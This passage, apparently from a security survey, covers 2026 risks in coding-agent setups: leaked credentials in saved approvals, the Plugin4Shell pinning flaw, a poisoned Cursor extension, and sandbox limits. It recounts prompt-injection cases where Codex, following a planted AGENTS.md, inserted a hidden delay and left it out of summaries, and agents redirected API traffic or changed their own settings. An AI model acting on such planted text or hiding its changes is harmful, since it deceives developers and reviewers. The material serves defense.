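Kapner and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse when reading a scanner's warning: whether a declaration is in the file, how a particular client (the agent program that reads the file) interprets it, and what happens when someone uses it. They scanned files to answer the first question and checked the clients' documentation to answer the second. They did not measure what happened in use.

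A project file can contain a line that turns on bypass mode. Claude Code now ignores that line, so when a scanner finds it, it is a serious weakness only if the developer runs an older version that still applies it. The researchers left this setting out of their main results.

The team made this kind of mistake with wildcard `find` rules. The scanner treated `Bash(find *)` as permission to run any command because `find` can run other commands through its `-exec` option, but Claude Code's wildcard rules exclude that option.

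The team had written a second program to check for errors, which downloaded the flagged repositories again and applied the same definitions. It confirmed 8,435 of the 8,547 findings it could settle. But both programs contained the same wrong assumption about `find`, so the second program missed the error, and only a comparison with Claude Code's documentation exposed it. The team withdrew 62 findings, 36 in settings files and 26 in skills, and the number of setups with a broad allow rule fell from 83 to 67.

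UpGuard had read the rule the same way, listing `find` among the dangerous permissions because of `-exec`. It found a rule for `find` in 29.0% of files, twice as many as for Python. If Claude Code already made the exception in January, that finding greatly overstated the risk. Kapner's team consulted documentation from September, so the exception may have been added after January.

A scanner can also miss rules that are broader than they look. The Red Hat scanner's list leaves out some build tools and Git commands that can run code, so the corrected figure of 67 may be too low.

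Warnings that combine several files are even harder to get right. The team tried a check that looked for a component with access to credentials connected to another that used the network. It flagged six repositories, but none had a real leak. In one, the scanner had mistaken code that counts a model's text tokens for code that reads access tokens. The other five were using a key normally, by sending it to the service that had issued it.

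The headline figure also depends on which checks the researchers chose to report. All 31 candidate checks together flagged 25.5% of setups. The six they considered reliable enough to report, including three for missing or badly formatted fields, flagged 17.9% after review. One researcher reviewed the results by hand and agreed with only 70.7% of the model's verdicts on disputed cases, but the total would stay between 17.8% and 18.3% even if every disputed case were accepted or rejected.

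### How a saved approval can contain a password

Suppose Claude Code needs to query a database and puts the password in the command. The developer sees that the command is harmless and chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains that the resulting allow rule covers either a pattern, such as `npm test *`, or one exact command. If it covers the exact command, Claude Code saves the password with it in plain text.

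A developer who approves a command is deciding whether it can run, and has little reason to think about where it will be stored. In February 2026 a security specialist wrote on the website ironPeak that he had made this mistake. He had approved commands after glancing at them for half a second, then noticed that he had committed the settings file to his repository with database passwords and API keys in it.

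To keep the file private, Claude Code adds it to the user's personal Git ignore list the first time it creates the file in a Git repository. That list stays on one computer, and Claude Code does not add the file to the project's `.gitignore`, which would travel with the code. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* quotes the security company Apiiro on cases this doesn't cover: a folder that becomes a repository later, a clone on another machine, and a file that someone has already committed. npm has separate rules for what goes into a package, and they don't exclude the file by default.

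This weakness needs no prompt injection. The agent does what its user asked, and the outsider only has to read a public file.

It also puts two pieces of security advice in conflict. An exact allow rule grants the least permission, but it stores the whole command, including any password in it. A wildcard rule can leave the password out, but it also permits commands that nobody has seen. Apiiro recommends approving patterns, which reduces the leak but may create the kind of broad rule that UpGuard counted. It also recommends keeping the secret in an environment variable and referring to it by name in the command, which is better because an exact rule then stores only the name. This works only if the developer sets the variable outside the command. The ironPeak author had also used environment variables, but the commands he approved included their values.

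### Counting the leaked secrets

Apiiro searched public GitHub between November 1 and 3, 2026, and found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories. About 1.1% of the copies (1,122) contained at least one secret. Together they contained 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud service. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days.

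News reports also gave larger totals of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* explains that these include older versions of the file, the shared project settings file and saved chat transcripts. The numbers fit together as follows:

| Where the secrets were | Number of secrets |
|---|---|
| Current copies of the project-local settings file | 1,379 |
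| Only in older versions of that file | 734 |
| Shared settings files and chat transcripts | 426 |
| Total | 2,539 |

The figure of 426 is the total minus the other two. Some coverage confused these categories. Cybernews attributed all 2,539 to the project-local file, and the summary of InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) called the 1,122 files "secrets". The smaller count is correct for saved approvals in files that anyone can open today.

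Apiiro counted a value as a secret if it matched a known key format or was a password or token beside the address of a public server. A model also had to classify the value as a secret. The company did not test whether the secrets worked, but one organization it notified confirmed that its key was live.

Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports a broader count by GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials. The count covered everything that reached GitHub between January 2025 and November 7, 2026, including files that people later removed. GitGuardian found 31,088 different credentials in 23,276 projects, and 5,343 of them, about one in six, worked when it detected them. This is the best available evidence that many of these leaks were usable.

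In the same data, the number of leaked credentials fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October. GitGuardian did not know the cause. Auto mode, which Anthropic had introduced in March, may be part of the explanation because people who use it see fewer approval prompts, but nobody has tested this.

### Secrets in npm packages

Publishing a package can expose the settings file even if the file never reaches GitHub. *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* reports that a scanner built by the security company Lakera checked about 46,500 new and updated npm packages and found 428 copies of the file. Of these, 33 copies, across 30 packages, contained credentials.

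TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* reported the results in April and called the credentials "live". Lakera's own post claims only that the files contained credentials. Some were test logins for local development, and counting those may help explain why Lakera found secrets in about one file in 13, while Apiiro found them in about one in 90. People who publish packages may also use more tokens in their commands.

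Some of the credentials were npm publishing tokens. Anyone who found a working one could publish a new version of the developer's package, as intruders did with tokens stolen from Nx and Cline. A token exposed in one package's settings file could therefore lead to malicious code in another package.

### Who put the files there, and how to remove them

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued in a response on the forum Hacker News that Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when creating it, so people must have created and committed the exposed copies by hand. He also recommended auto mode and GitHub's secret scanning.

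The evidence contradicts him on how the files were created. GitGuardian examined about 3,000 of the leaks and found every secret in a rule with the exact form that Claude Code's prompt writes. Apiiro found that in 539 of 1,105 repositories, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file. This shows that developers often weren't handling the file by hand, but not that Claude acted unasked, since the user may have told it to commit everything in the folder.

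Cherny said his team was looking for ways to prevent the problem, including a basic scan for secrets. When a reader pointed out that auto mode could expose secrets in the same way, he agreed. Users had been reporting the issue on GitHub since August 2025.

Ordinary scanning catches many of these secrets but misses many others. According to iTnews, the scanner gitleaks flagged 564 of Apiiro's 1,122 files, TruffleHog flagged 643, and the two together missed 215. These tools mainly detect keys by their format, such as a known prefix or a long random string, so they can miss a database password in a command that looks like any other word.

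Blocking the file by name avoids that difficulty. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends adding it to each project's `.gitignore` and, for paying customers, setting a rule that rejects uploads of it. The rule checks only newly added files, so a team has to remove existing copies first.

Anyone who has already published the file should replace every credential it ever contained before deleting it, because deleting it from the repository does not remove other copies. Older versions remain in the project's history, and Apiiro found 211 forks that held the same secrets as the originals. Published npm packages are permanent. GitGuardian also found one token in 559 versions of a single public Docker image (a packaged copy of a program).

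### Testing whether a task needs a permission

A permission that a scanner reports as broad may still be necessary for the task. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether permissions were needed by removing them. Its tool examines instruction files and checks whether the task needs the access those files tell an agent to use.

In their main example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function in a small Python program. The project's instruction file also tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server. Aletheia handles this in four steps:

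1. A model translates the instruction into separate permissions: to read the archive, to run the transfer program and to connect to the server.
2. An agent does the task in a sandbox that grants all three, along with the access that any renaming job needs.
3. Aletheia restores the project and repeats the task with one permission missing, then does the same for each of the others. The instruction file stays unchanged throughout.
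4. The same tests check the program after every run.

Aletheia calls a permission *p* unnecessary if the program passes its tests both with and without *p*, and if removing *p* reduces what the agent can do. The last condition is written *A*(*C*⁻ᵖ) ⊊ *A*(*C*), where *A*(*C*) is everything the full sandbox allows and *A*(*C*⁻ᵖ) is what it allows without *p*. This condition matters when permissions overlap. If the instruction file also includes permission to read the whole folder, the agent can still read the archive after the archive permission is removed, so a successful run doesn't show that the program can work without that access. Testing a file with *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs.

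A failed run doesn't prove that the task needed the missing permission, because the agent may have failed for another reason. A developer also can't safely remove every permission that Aletheia flags. If either of two editing tools would do the job, the agent can lose one but not both.

The researchers tried Aletheia on the 314 malicious instruction files from AIShellJack, the earlier test of Cursor and Copilot, and on 85 harmless files, mostly from real projects. Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files and three of the harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

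These results are promising, but the test was easy in one respect. Every run used GPT-5.5 for the same task, renaming a function, which needs so little access that almost any malicious request stands out. A legitimate instruction to publish a release would also be unnecessary for that task, and Shi and colleagues accept that a flagged permission does not prove bad intent. The low rate of false alarms may also partly reflect the sandbox, because Aletheia cannot test a permission for a tool that the sandbox lacks, and instructions from other projects may well name such tools.

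Some attacks need no extra permission. In one AIShellJack test, the agent wrote malicious code into the project's main program. The agent already needs to edit source code for its task, and the altered program might still pass its tests. Aletheia would probably miss such an attack.

A team could test its allow rules the same way, by removing one and repeating some typical tasks. This would answer a question the Red Hat scan leaves open, but the team would need enough different tasks to cover what its developers do in a normal month.

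### Private repositories and actual attacks

These counts come from public code, and private code may be worse. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* found that internal repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets written into files. Fewer people can read internal repositories, but a coding agent that follows an injected instruction may be able to read them. Nobody has published a similar comparison for broad allow rules or unpinned MCP servers. Companies can restrict both through managed settings, so they could be either more or less common in private repositories.

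The counts also don't show what an agent could do on a particular machine. A broad Python rule has no effect in auto mode, and a sandbox may limit what a permitted command can reach. A project with no weak settings can still be risky to work on, because Claude Code combines the project's allow rules with those in the developer's own file, which a scan of the repository doesn't cover. The Red Hat study also counts each repository once, however many people use it.

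There is even less evidence about attacks, as none of these studies measured how often someone exploited a weak setting. Apiiro did not report whether anyone had used the secrets it found, and in April TechTalks wrote that no automated exploitation of the settings files was publicly known. A Check Point security specialist told the site that attackers would probably follow, since researchers had already found a repeatable way to collect the credentials. Malware had already used a similar method in September 2025, when the Shai-Hulud worm ran TruffleHog on its victims' files to search for secrets. The same method could reach approvals saved on a developer's laptop.

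Researchers could measure this by publishing settings files with decoy credentials that give access to nothing valuable, then recording how soon anyone tries to use them.

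## Plugins, extensions and dependencies as untrusted input, April to November 2026

A carefully configured project can still load something harmful, because much of what it loads comes from other people. Coding agents accept plugins, which bundle skills, hooks and MCP servers. Code editors accept extensions, and most projects depend on outside libraries. Anyone who can change one of these can supply text or code to the agent, so all of them count as untrusted input.

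Researchers often treat attacks through add-ons as supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with something victims get from a trusted supplier. The malicious releases of Nx and Cline worked this way. The comparison explains how a bad add-on reaches its victims better than it explains what happens next, because the harmful part can be ordinary text, and the agent may act on it weeks later with whatever access its user has by then.

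### Trust in people the user never chose

Someone who installs a plugin trusts its author and everyone the author relies on, including the maintainers of its libraries and the operators of its remote servers. npm users have the same problem with the libraries that their libraries depend on. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* points out that a plugin also starts with the user's permissions, so a malicious one doesn't need to gain more.

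AIR, a security company, built a malicious skill that took control of more than 26,000 agents. It also found 925 skills in active use whose original maintainers no longer controlled the repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR sells a vetted plugin marketplace, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Its figures count agents reached, whether or not they were harmed, but they suggest that many people use skills without knowing who controls them.

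A single plugin may soon reach users of several products. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that five companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Cursor's maker Anysphere, published a common plugin format on August 6.

Reviewing a plugin helps only if the reviewed version is the one that runs. Pinning is meant to guarantee this, but it can't cover everything a plugin uses. Red Hat (2026) gives the example of a plugin that connects to a remote MCP server, whose operator can change what the server sends to the agent without changing the plugin's files and without a commit or a review. Similarly, a project that takes a GitHub action from another project's main branch runs whatever is on that branch at the time.

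### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

A plugin marketplace usually pins a plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character string that Git calculates from a snapshot of the code, so changed code gets a different hash. In May 2026, AIR's Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked which commit they received. The researchers published the flaw on September 17 and named it Plugin4Shell.

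Git lets people name branches almost anything, including a string that looks like a commit hash. An attacker who controls a plugin's repository can use this as follows:

1. The attacker submits a harmless version of the plugin. The marketplace's reviewers approve it and pin its hash.
2. The attacker creates a branch with that hash as its name, puts malicious code on it and makes it the repository's default branch.
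3. The agent downloads the repository and asks Git for the hash. Git finds both a branch and a commit that match, and chooses the branch.
4. The agent installs the malicious code and reports that it has installed the pinned commit.

Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw. It fetched the right commit but then referred to it as `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's label for whatever it fetched last. If an attacker named the default branch `FETCH_HEAD`, Gemini CLI could install that branch's code instead of the commit.

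AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace pins a new version, the malicious code reaches people who already have the plugin, without any action on their part. The attacker still needs control of the plugin's repository and, to reach those existing users, marketplace approval for the update. The branch-name version also needs a Git host that allows branch names that look like hashes. GitHub refuses such names, but Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

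The fix is a single comparison. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, a report for The Next Web, describes it as one line of code that looks up the commit actually in the folder and stops the installation if it doesn't match the pin. AIR told the four vendors in June, and by September 21 two of them had added a fix:

| Agent | Status on September 21, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179 |
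| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

GitHub replied that its own platform blocks such branch names, according to *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* (ilsoftware.it). The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. GitHub is right about plugins on its platform, and Copilot users can protect themselves for now by installing only those. But the agent can make the comparison wherever the plugin comes from, and it is odd to leave such an easy check to the host. Restricting plugins to GitHub doesn't help Gemini CLI users, whom Google directs to Antigravity.

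AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. That claim depends on a narrow definition, since Cline's unauthorized release came seven months earlier. However, Cline's attacker exploited a build system, while Plugin4Shell is a flaw in how the agents themselves install add-ons. Relying on a reviewed, pinned version, as security teams recommend, does not protect users from it.

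### From a partner's key to a tampered extension

Attackers can also steal the credentials used to publish or distribute an add-on. Pillar Security describes an attacker who got a token through a misconfigured build job and used it to publish an extension on OpenVSX. The extension tried to use victims' coding agents to collect secrets. In October 2026, an attacker reached Cursor users through a longer series of steps.

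Cursor shared records of coding agent sessions with Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs AI models for others. Fireworks had two breaches in October. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that in the breach Fireworks discovered on October 6, the intruder used internal credentials to read customers' environment variables. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) adds that on October 24 an intruder reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider. Cursor does not attribute its own losses to either breach in particular.

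Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on November 13, traces the rest:

1. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, and used it to copy session records from a storage bucket. Most of the records dated from 2025.
2. A small number of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed. Starting with those, the attacker got into online tools that Cursor used.
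3. Those tools gave access to archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials.
4. On October 29, the attacker used a stolen credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace.

The altered copies were available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. At most 5,000 users requested the affected versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, so no more than that received the malware. Cursor has not said how many machines ran it.

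The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that the code added the attacker's SSH key to the machine and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could log in. On most machines the login would have failed, because the malware contained errors and the extension lacked the administrator rights to turn on the SSH service. The malware still sent details of the machine to the attacker and installed a program that kept running after the user removed the extension.

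Those details included the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials, but not their values. Calum Hall of the security firm Phorion, quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), thought the attacker would use the names to decide which machines to go after first. Cursor later established that the malware was never on OpenVSX, which also supplies extensions to other editors, although the same article had said it was. Microsoft found no malicious copy on its own marketplace or on npm either, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026), and Anthropic told Microsoft that nobody had breached its systems.

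Parts of this chain were ordinary credential theft, but others fit the definition of a configuration weakness because Cursor's systems gave away more than a task required, which did little harm until someone stole a key.

| Link | Kind | Change that would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker obtained the key issued to Fireworks | Credential theft | Accept the key only from Fireworks' network, which helps unless the attacker is already inside it |
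| Session records shared for training contained working credentials | Configuration weakness | Remove credentials before sharing the records |
| The attacker logged in to Cursor's online tools | Credential theft | Replace credentials often enough that old ones no longer work |
| Internal data contained a credential for the marketplace cache | Configuration weakness | Scan internal data for credentials and move them to protected storage |
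| The marketplace delivered files that OpenVSX had never published | Configuration weakness | Compare each cached file with the original before delivering it |

Cursor had made the Fireworks key read-only, which kept the attacker from changing the records, but the attacker only needed to read them. Cursor's account of the incident mentions no prompt injection, so the main connection with coding agents is the records. An agent handles credentials while it works, and anything that stores the session may also store those credentials, as with Claude Code's saved approvals.

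The weakness in the cache resembles Plugin4Shell. Users requested an extension by name and version and received a file that matched both, but evidently nothing confirmed that its contents came from Anthropic. Cline's build cache had a similar weakness.

Cursor ships its editor from a separate code hosting system that the attacker never entered, and the attack exposed no release signing keys. Cline's nightly credentials, by contrast, could also publish production releases. Since the incident, Cursor has rebuilt the marketplace, replaced all credentials in its internal systems, stopped using Fireworks and, if its providers allow it, restricted where credentials work.

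A better-written extension could have stolen more. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX found that any extension in Cursor can read the API keys and login tokens that the editor keeps in a local database. In *CursorJacking*, Paz reports that Cursor left users to decide what to trust and compared an extension to any other program on the machine. Cursor had not fixed the problem when Paz wrote. The comparison is partly fair, because an extension running with the user's rights can read many other files. But the October victims had chosen a well-known extension from Anthropic and received an attacker's version of it, so choosing carefully would not have protected them.

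By early November, Wiz had counted at least 14 AI platforms with security incidents since the start of October. It found no flaw common to them and too little evidence to blame one group. Wiz also tracked keys stolen from two customers of these platforms. Someone tested each within 30 minutes, but heavy use began on the fourth day in one case and after a week in the other. A company that replaces its keys on the day of a breach can therefore still prevent most of this kind of damage.

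### When a dependency writes instructions

An attack on a coding agent can deliver text instead of the program that a conventional supply-chain attack requires. Skills are the most direct example because the harness puts their instructions in the model's context. Red Hat considers skills the only part of a Claude Code plugin without an automated defense.

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 malicious skill files. Vaughan gives success rates of 95.5% to 96.1% on Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% on Qwen Code, so a malicious skill seems to usually work in those two agents once a user has installed it. The test didn't measure how common such skills are, since every file was malicious. Vaughan was writing for Codex users, but these rates don't cover Codex.

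Ordinary libraries can also write instructions for coding agents. In April, NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* described a test in which a developer asked Codex to change the greeting printed by a small program. The program used a library that NVIDIA's security testers had written. Codex started the task in an isolated environment where the agent had no internet access.

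The build step ran the library, which first checked for an environment variable that marks a Codex environment, so that it would do nothing suspicious on an ordinary machine. After finding the variable, it created an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the delay out of all summaries. Codex added the delay and inserted a comment with a request that any other AI tool summarizing the pull request not mention the delay.

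OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds little to the risk already posed by a compromised dependency. NVIDIA accepts that the attacker must already be able to run code in the project.

OpenAI is right about access. The library could have edited the source file itself. It could even have caused the delay directly, because the program called the library each time it ran. Persuading a model to do the same thing adds a step, and the model might refuse.

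NVIDIA's argument about concealment is stronger. If a library edits the source itself, it leaves a change that nobody asked for, which Codex or a reviewer may flag as unexplained. If Codex makes the change, it appears as part of the agent's work, with a description that matches the developer's request. The library could not send anything out of the isolated environment, but the change would leave in the pull request. The delay would also stay in the program after the developer removed the library.

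The concealment worked only on people who relied on the description. The planted instructions also told Codex to leave out the change the developer wanted, so anyone who read the code should have noticed a five-minute pause and the old greeting. A real attacker could have been subtler, but the test is still a good reason to read the changes and not only the agent's summary.

NVIDIA recommends pinning exact versions of libraries and monitoring instruction files for unexpected changes. A harness could also ignore any instruction file that appears after a task has started until the user confirms it. That would have stopped this attack, and it would rarely interrupt legitimate tasks, since few of them need new instructions halfway through.

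### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

An attacker may be able to deliver the file without a library. In October, Forever Security, which monitors coding agents on its customers' computers, stopped an agent from installing `function-color`, a malicious npm package. Gal Weizman and Omer Samet of Forever traced the instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Nobody knew how the file had got there, though TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers suspected it came from a website.

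Websites can do this because Chrome, Edge and Firefox save downloads to that folder without asking where each file should go. Operating systems normally ask before running a downloaded program, but a text file doesn't trigger the question. The attack still requires the user to start an agent in the Downloads folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) notes that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

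People do start agents in that folder, perhaps to sort files or read a document they have just saved. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half of Forever's customers had done so at least occasionally, and that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. Without the total number of sessions, we can't tell what share started there, but the attack clearly doesn't require users to do anything very strange.

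Weizman and Samet repeated the attack on Codex with the original file. They then wrote a different file for Claude Code, which was harder to fool.

| Agent | What the agent did | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Changed its own settings and installed the package | More than 90% |
| Claude Code | Changed a setting so that its requests went to the researchers' server | About 50% |
| Claude Code | Also ran the researchers' code in the same session | About 20% |

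The files and goals differed, so the rates don't measure how much safer one product is than the other. Most of the Codex tests replaced the malware with a harmless program that opened the calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine.

The file for Codex looked like a long set of engineering guidelines. Its dullness seems to have helped, because Codex refused a short request to install the package but, when given the long version, added an MCP server to its settings file before starting the user's task. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports that this file applies to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions in other folders also loaded the attacker's server.

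The Claude Code attack used `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the setting Check Point had used to capture API keys in 2025. Anthropic's fix for that flaw applies only until the user accepts the trust dialog, so it doesn't help if the agent changes the setting during a session. The planted file described the new address as a company's internal gateway, and each redirected request carried the user's login token. The researchers used a captured token to take over the account. Their server could also pose as the model the next time Claude Code started in the folder, and send it commands to run outside the sandbox.

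Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have no bug to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as designed. This is the researchers' judgment, not a reply from either company, and it is too generous. An agent can follow a project's guidelines without permission to change settings for the whole computer. Microsoft and AWS treated the same ability as a flaw in Copilot and Kiro, and fixed it. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve a change like the one in this attack, which is a reasonable minimum for Codex too.

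The changed Codex settings also let the attacker's program run later, with whatever rights the user has at that time. Suppose a developer uses Codex to tidy her Downloads folder on Monday, and on Thursday opens a project with access to her company's production servers. The attacker's program starts again on Thursday and can use that access, even though she didn't have the project open when the file arrived.

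Conventional malware can also act after a delay, as with the altered Claude Code extension, which installed a program that kept running. The more important difference with an attack through text is that the attacker can leave the agent to find credentials and choose commands that suit each machine. Such an attack is somewhat less reliable than a malicious library, because the model has to follow the planted text and the harness has to allow the resulting actions.

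Cleanup also takes more than the usual response to a malicious package, which is to remove it from the registry. npm has removed `function-color`, which makes copies of this AGENTS.md file much less dangerous, but the same text could name another package, and a registry can't delete files people have already downloaded. Deleting the file also leaves the changed settings in place. A Codex user who finds one of these files should check `~/.codex/config.toml` for MCP servers they didn't add. A Claude Code user should check the folder's `.claude/settings.json` for an unfamiliar `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` and replace the login token if they find one.

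## Limiting what a misdirected agent can do, 2026

A developer can't inspect every file, web page and library that an agent will read, and no known training method or filter stops every prompt injection. Several designs from 2026 therefore assume that an agent will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and limit what it can reach or change when it does. Jha and colleagues list enforceable limits on an agent's authority among the main open problems for coding agents.

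Such limits work even if nobody recognizes the hostile text. But they also apply to ordinary tasks, so each one stops the agent from doing something a developer may want.

### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's security testers consider three controls mandatory for coding agents. The first restricts which network addresses the agent's processes can contact. This prevents an attacker from sending data out or opening a remote shell, in which a program on the developer's machine connects to the attacker and accepts commands. NVIDIA recommends a short list of permitted destinations, approval for anything else, and a company-wide blocklist that individual developers can't override. These restrictions make it harder for the agent to read unfamiliar documentation or test against a new outside service. On LangSmith's hosted sandboxes, for example, LangChain tells organizations with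 restricted networking to file a support ticket if they need addresses outside its managed list.

The restriction should also cover DNS, the system that translates domain names into addresses, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines, applied its list of permitted sites to web requests but not to DNS lookups, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). The gap affected versions up to 0.32.x, according to VulDB's *Docker Sandboxes up to 0.32.x DNS Resolution communication channel to intended endpoints*.

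NVIDIA's second requirement is to block writes outside the workspace, the project folder where the agent is working. This removes most of the ways an attacker could alter the rest of the machine. Without it, an agent could edit a file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, or install a tampered copy of Python that runs in place of the real one. The block hinders agents that have to install a tool for the whole machine or work on two related repositories. NVIDIA would let users approve some of these writes individually, but never writes to files known to be sensitive.

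The third is to block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are. This helps prevent commands from running without effective review, since an agent that can add a hook or an MCP server can start a program that nobody has approved. NVIDIA would require the user to edit these files by hand, with no option to approve the agent's change, which is stricter than the confirmation that AWS added to Kiro. Because users approve the great majority of permission prompts, the ban seems worth the inconvenience for hooks and MCP servers. It is harder to justify for instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which NVIDIA also includes, because asking an agent to draft one is an ordinary request and the file doesn't start a program by itself. For these files, showing the user the proposed text and asking for approval would be a reasonable compromise.

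NVIDIA also recommends six further controls:

| Control | Condition for escalation it weakens | Work it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Block reads outside the workspace | Something valuable is accessible | Using shared code, or a key that Git needs for a private repository |
| Put the editor, hooks and MCP servers in the sandbox too | A command can run without effective review | Using extensions that need other programs on the machine |
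| Give the sandbox its own kernel (the core of an operating system), usually with a virtual machine | Something valuable is accessible, if an attacker exploits a kernel flaw | Starting quickly and running on a small laptop |
| Ask every time an action would cross the sandbox boundary | A command can run without effective review | Long unattended sessions |
| Supply secrets from outside the sandbox | Something valuable is accessible | Running programs that expect to read a key directly |
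| Replace the sandbox regularly | Something valuable is accessible | Reusing installed tools and cached files |

Asking for approval every time could tire people into approving by reflex again. NVIDIA still considers a saved approval inadequate for these actions, because it also covers later ones that nobody has seen. In OpenAI's illustration of Codex at work, only a small share of actions needed to go outside the sandbox. At that rate, a developer would face far fewer prompts than if every command needed approval, but still a fair number in a long session.

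### Why the operating system should enforce the limits

A harness checks a command's text against its rules before the command runs, but it can't monitor what the program does once it has started. If a rule allows `npm test`, the tests can start a script, and that script can start another program, without another tool call for the harness to check. An operating-system sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS, applies to the first process and every process it starts.

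A flaw in Cursor shows that text rules can fail even when they are strict. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃* describes research that Pillar Security published in January 2026. Cursor treated some built-in shell commands as safe and ran them without approval, even if the user's list of allowed commands was empty. An injected instruction could use one of these built-in commands to change an environment variable. When the developer later approved an ordinary Git command, Git read the variable and started the attacker's program. Cursor fixed this in version 2.3, and its documentation now describes the list of allowed commands as a best-effort feature that attackers may be able to bypass.

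Pillar concluded that the industry should give up such lists and let agents run commands freely only in isolation. NVIDIA would keep command rules as a backup in case someone sets up the sandbox incorrectly. NVIDIA's advice seems better, since a deny rule takes little effort and may still catch a mistake. Docker accepts that the Cursor attack would still run a program inside one of its sandboxes, but says the program would find no SSH key to steal.

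### Programs that remain outside

A sandbox covers only the processes that start inside it. The harness may start hooks and MCP servers outside it, with the user's full rights. The editor and its extensions usually run outside it too, but they read the project folder, which the agent can change. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported that, for several coding agents, trusted programs outside the sandbox later acted on files written inside it.

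Claude Code had a flaw of this kind before version 2.1.2. According to vuln.today's *Claude Code CVE-2026-25725* (2026), code in the sandbox could create a project settings file containing hooks, which would run with the user's privileges when Claude Code restarted. The sandbox limited what the code could do, but not what the harness would later do with the file. NVIDIA's ban on configuration changes addresses this problem directly.

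A virtual machine doesn't solve the problem either if the host computer it runs on acts on the agent's files. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes Docker Sandboxes* lists a flaw, CVE-2026-121614, that involved the same Git setting as GitSpawn. Docker's software ran some Git commands on the host without neutralizing the project's settings. If the sandbox could write to the developer's copy of the project, code inside the sandbox could choose a program for the host to run. Docker fixed this in version 0.50.0. By mid-November, the page listed 12 Docker Sandboxes flaws for 2026. The most severe let a malicious sandbox on macOS read or change files outside the shared folder.

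Docker Sandboxes has fairly strict defaults in other respects. @IT reports that each sandbox has its own kernel and file system, and that the network blocks connections unless a rule allows them. Some other defaults favor convenience. The table combines those in @IT's report with those in Docker's *Manage credentials*:

| Default in Docker Sandboxes | What an attacker may do with it | Stricter choice |
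|---|---|---|
| The sandbox works directly on the developer's project folder | Change a Git hook or build script that later runs on the host | Use `--clone`, which gives the agent its own copy |
| A stored service key is available to every sandbox | Misuse the same key from any of them | Store a separate key for one sandbox |
| Agents share a writable collection of skills | Change a skill that an agent in another sandbox will load | Turn off sharing when creating the sandbox |
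| Programs inside can ask the host to sign with an SSH key, if the kit allows it | Log in to a permitted server while the sandbox is running, without copying the key | Turn off SSH agent forwarding |

Besides checking whether a product has a sandbox, a team should therefore find out which folders the sandbox shares and which programs on the host will later read them.

### CapScope and separate permissions for each agent

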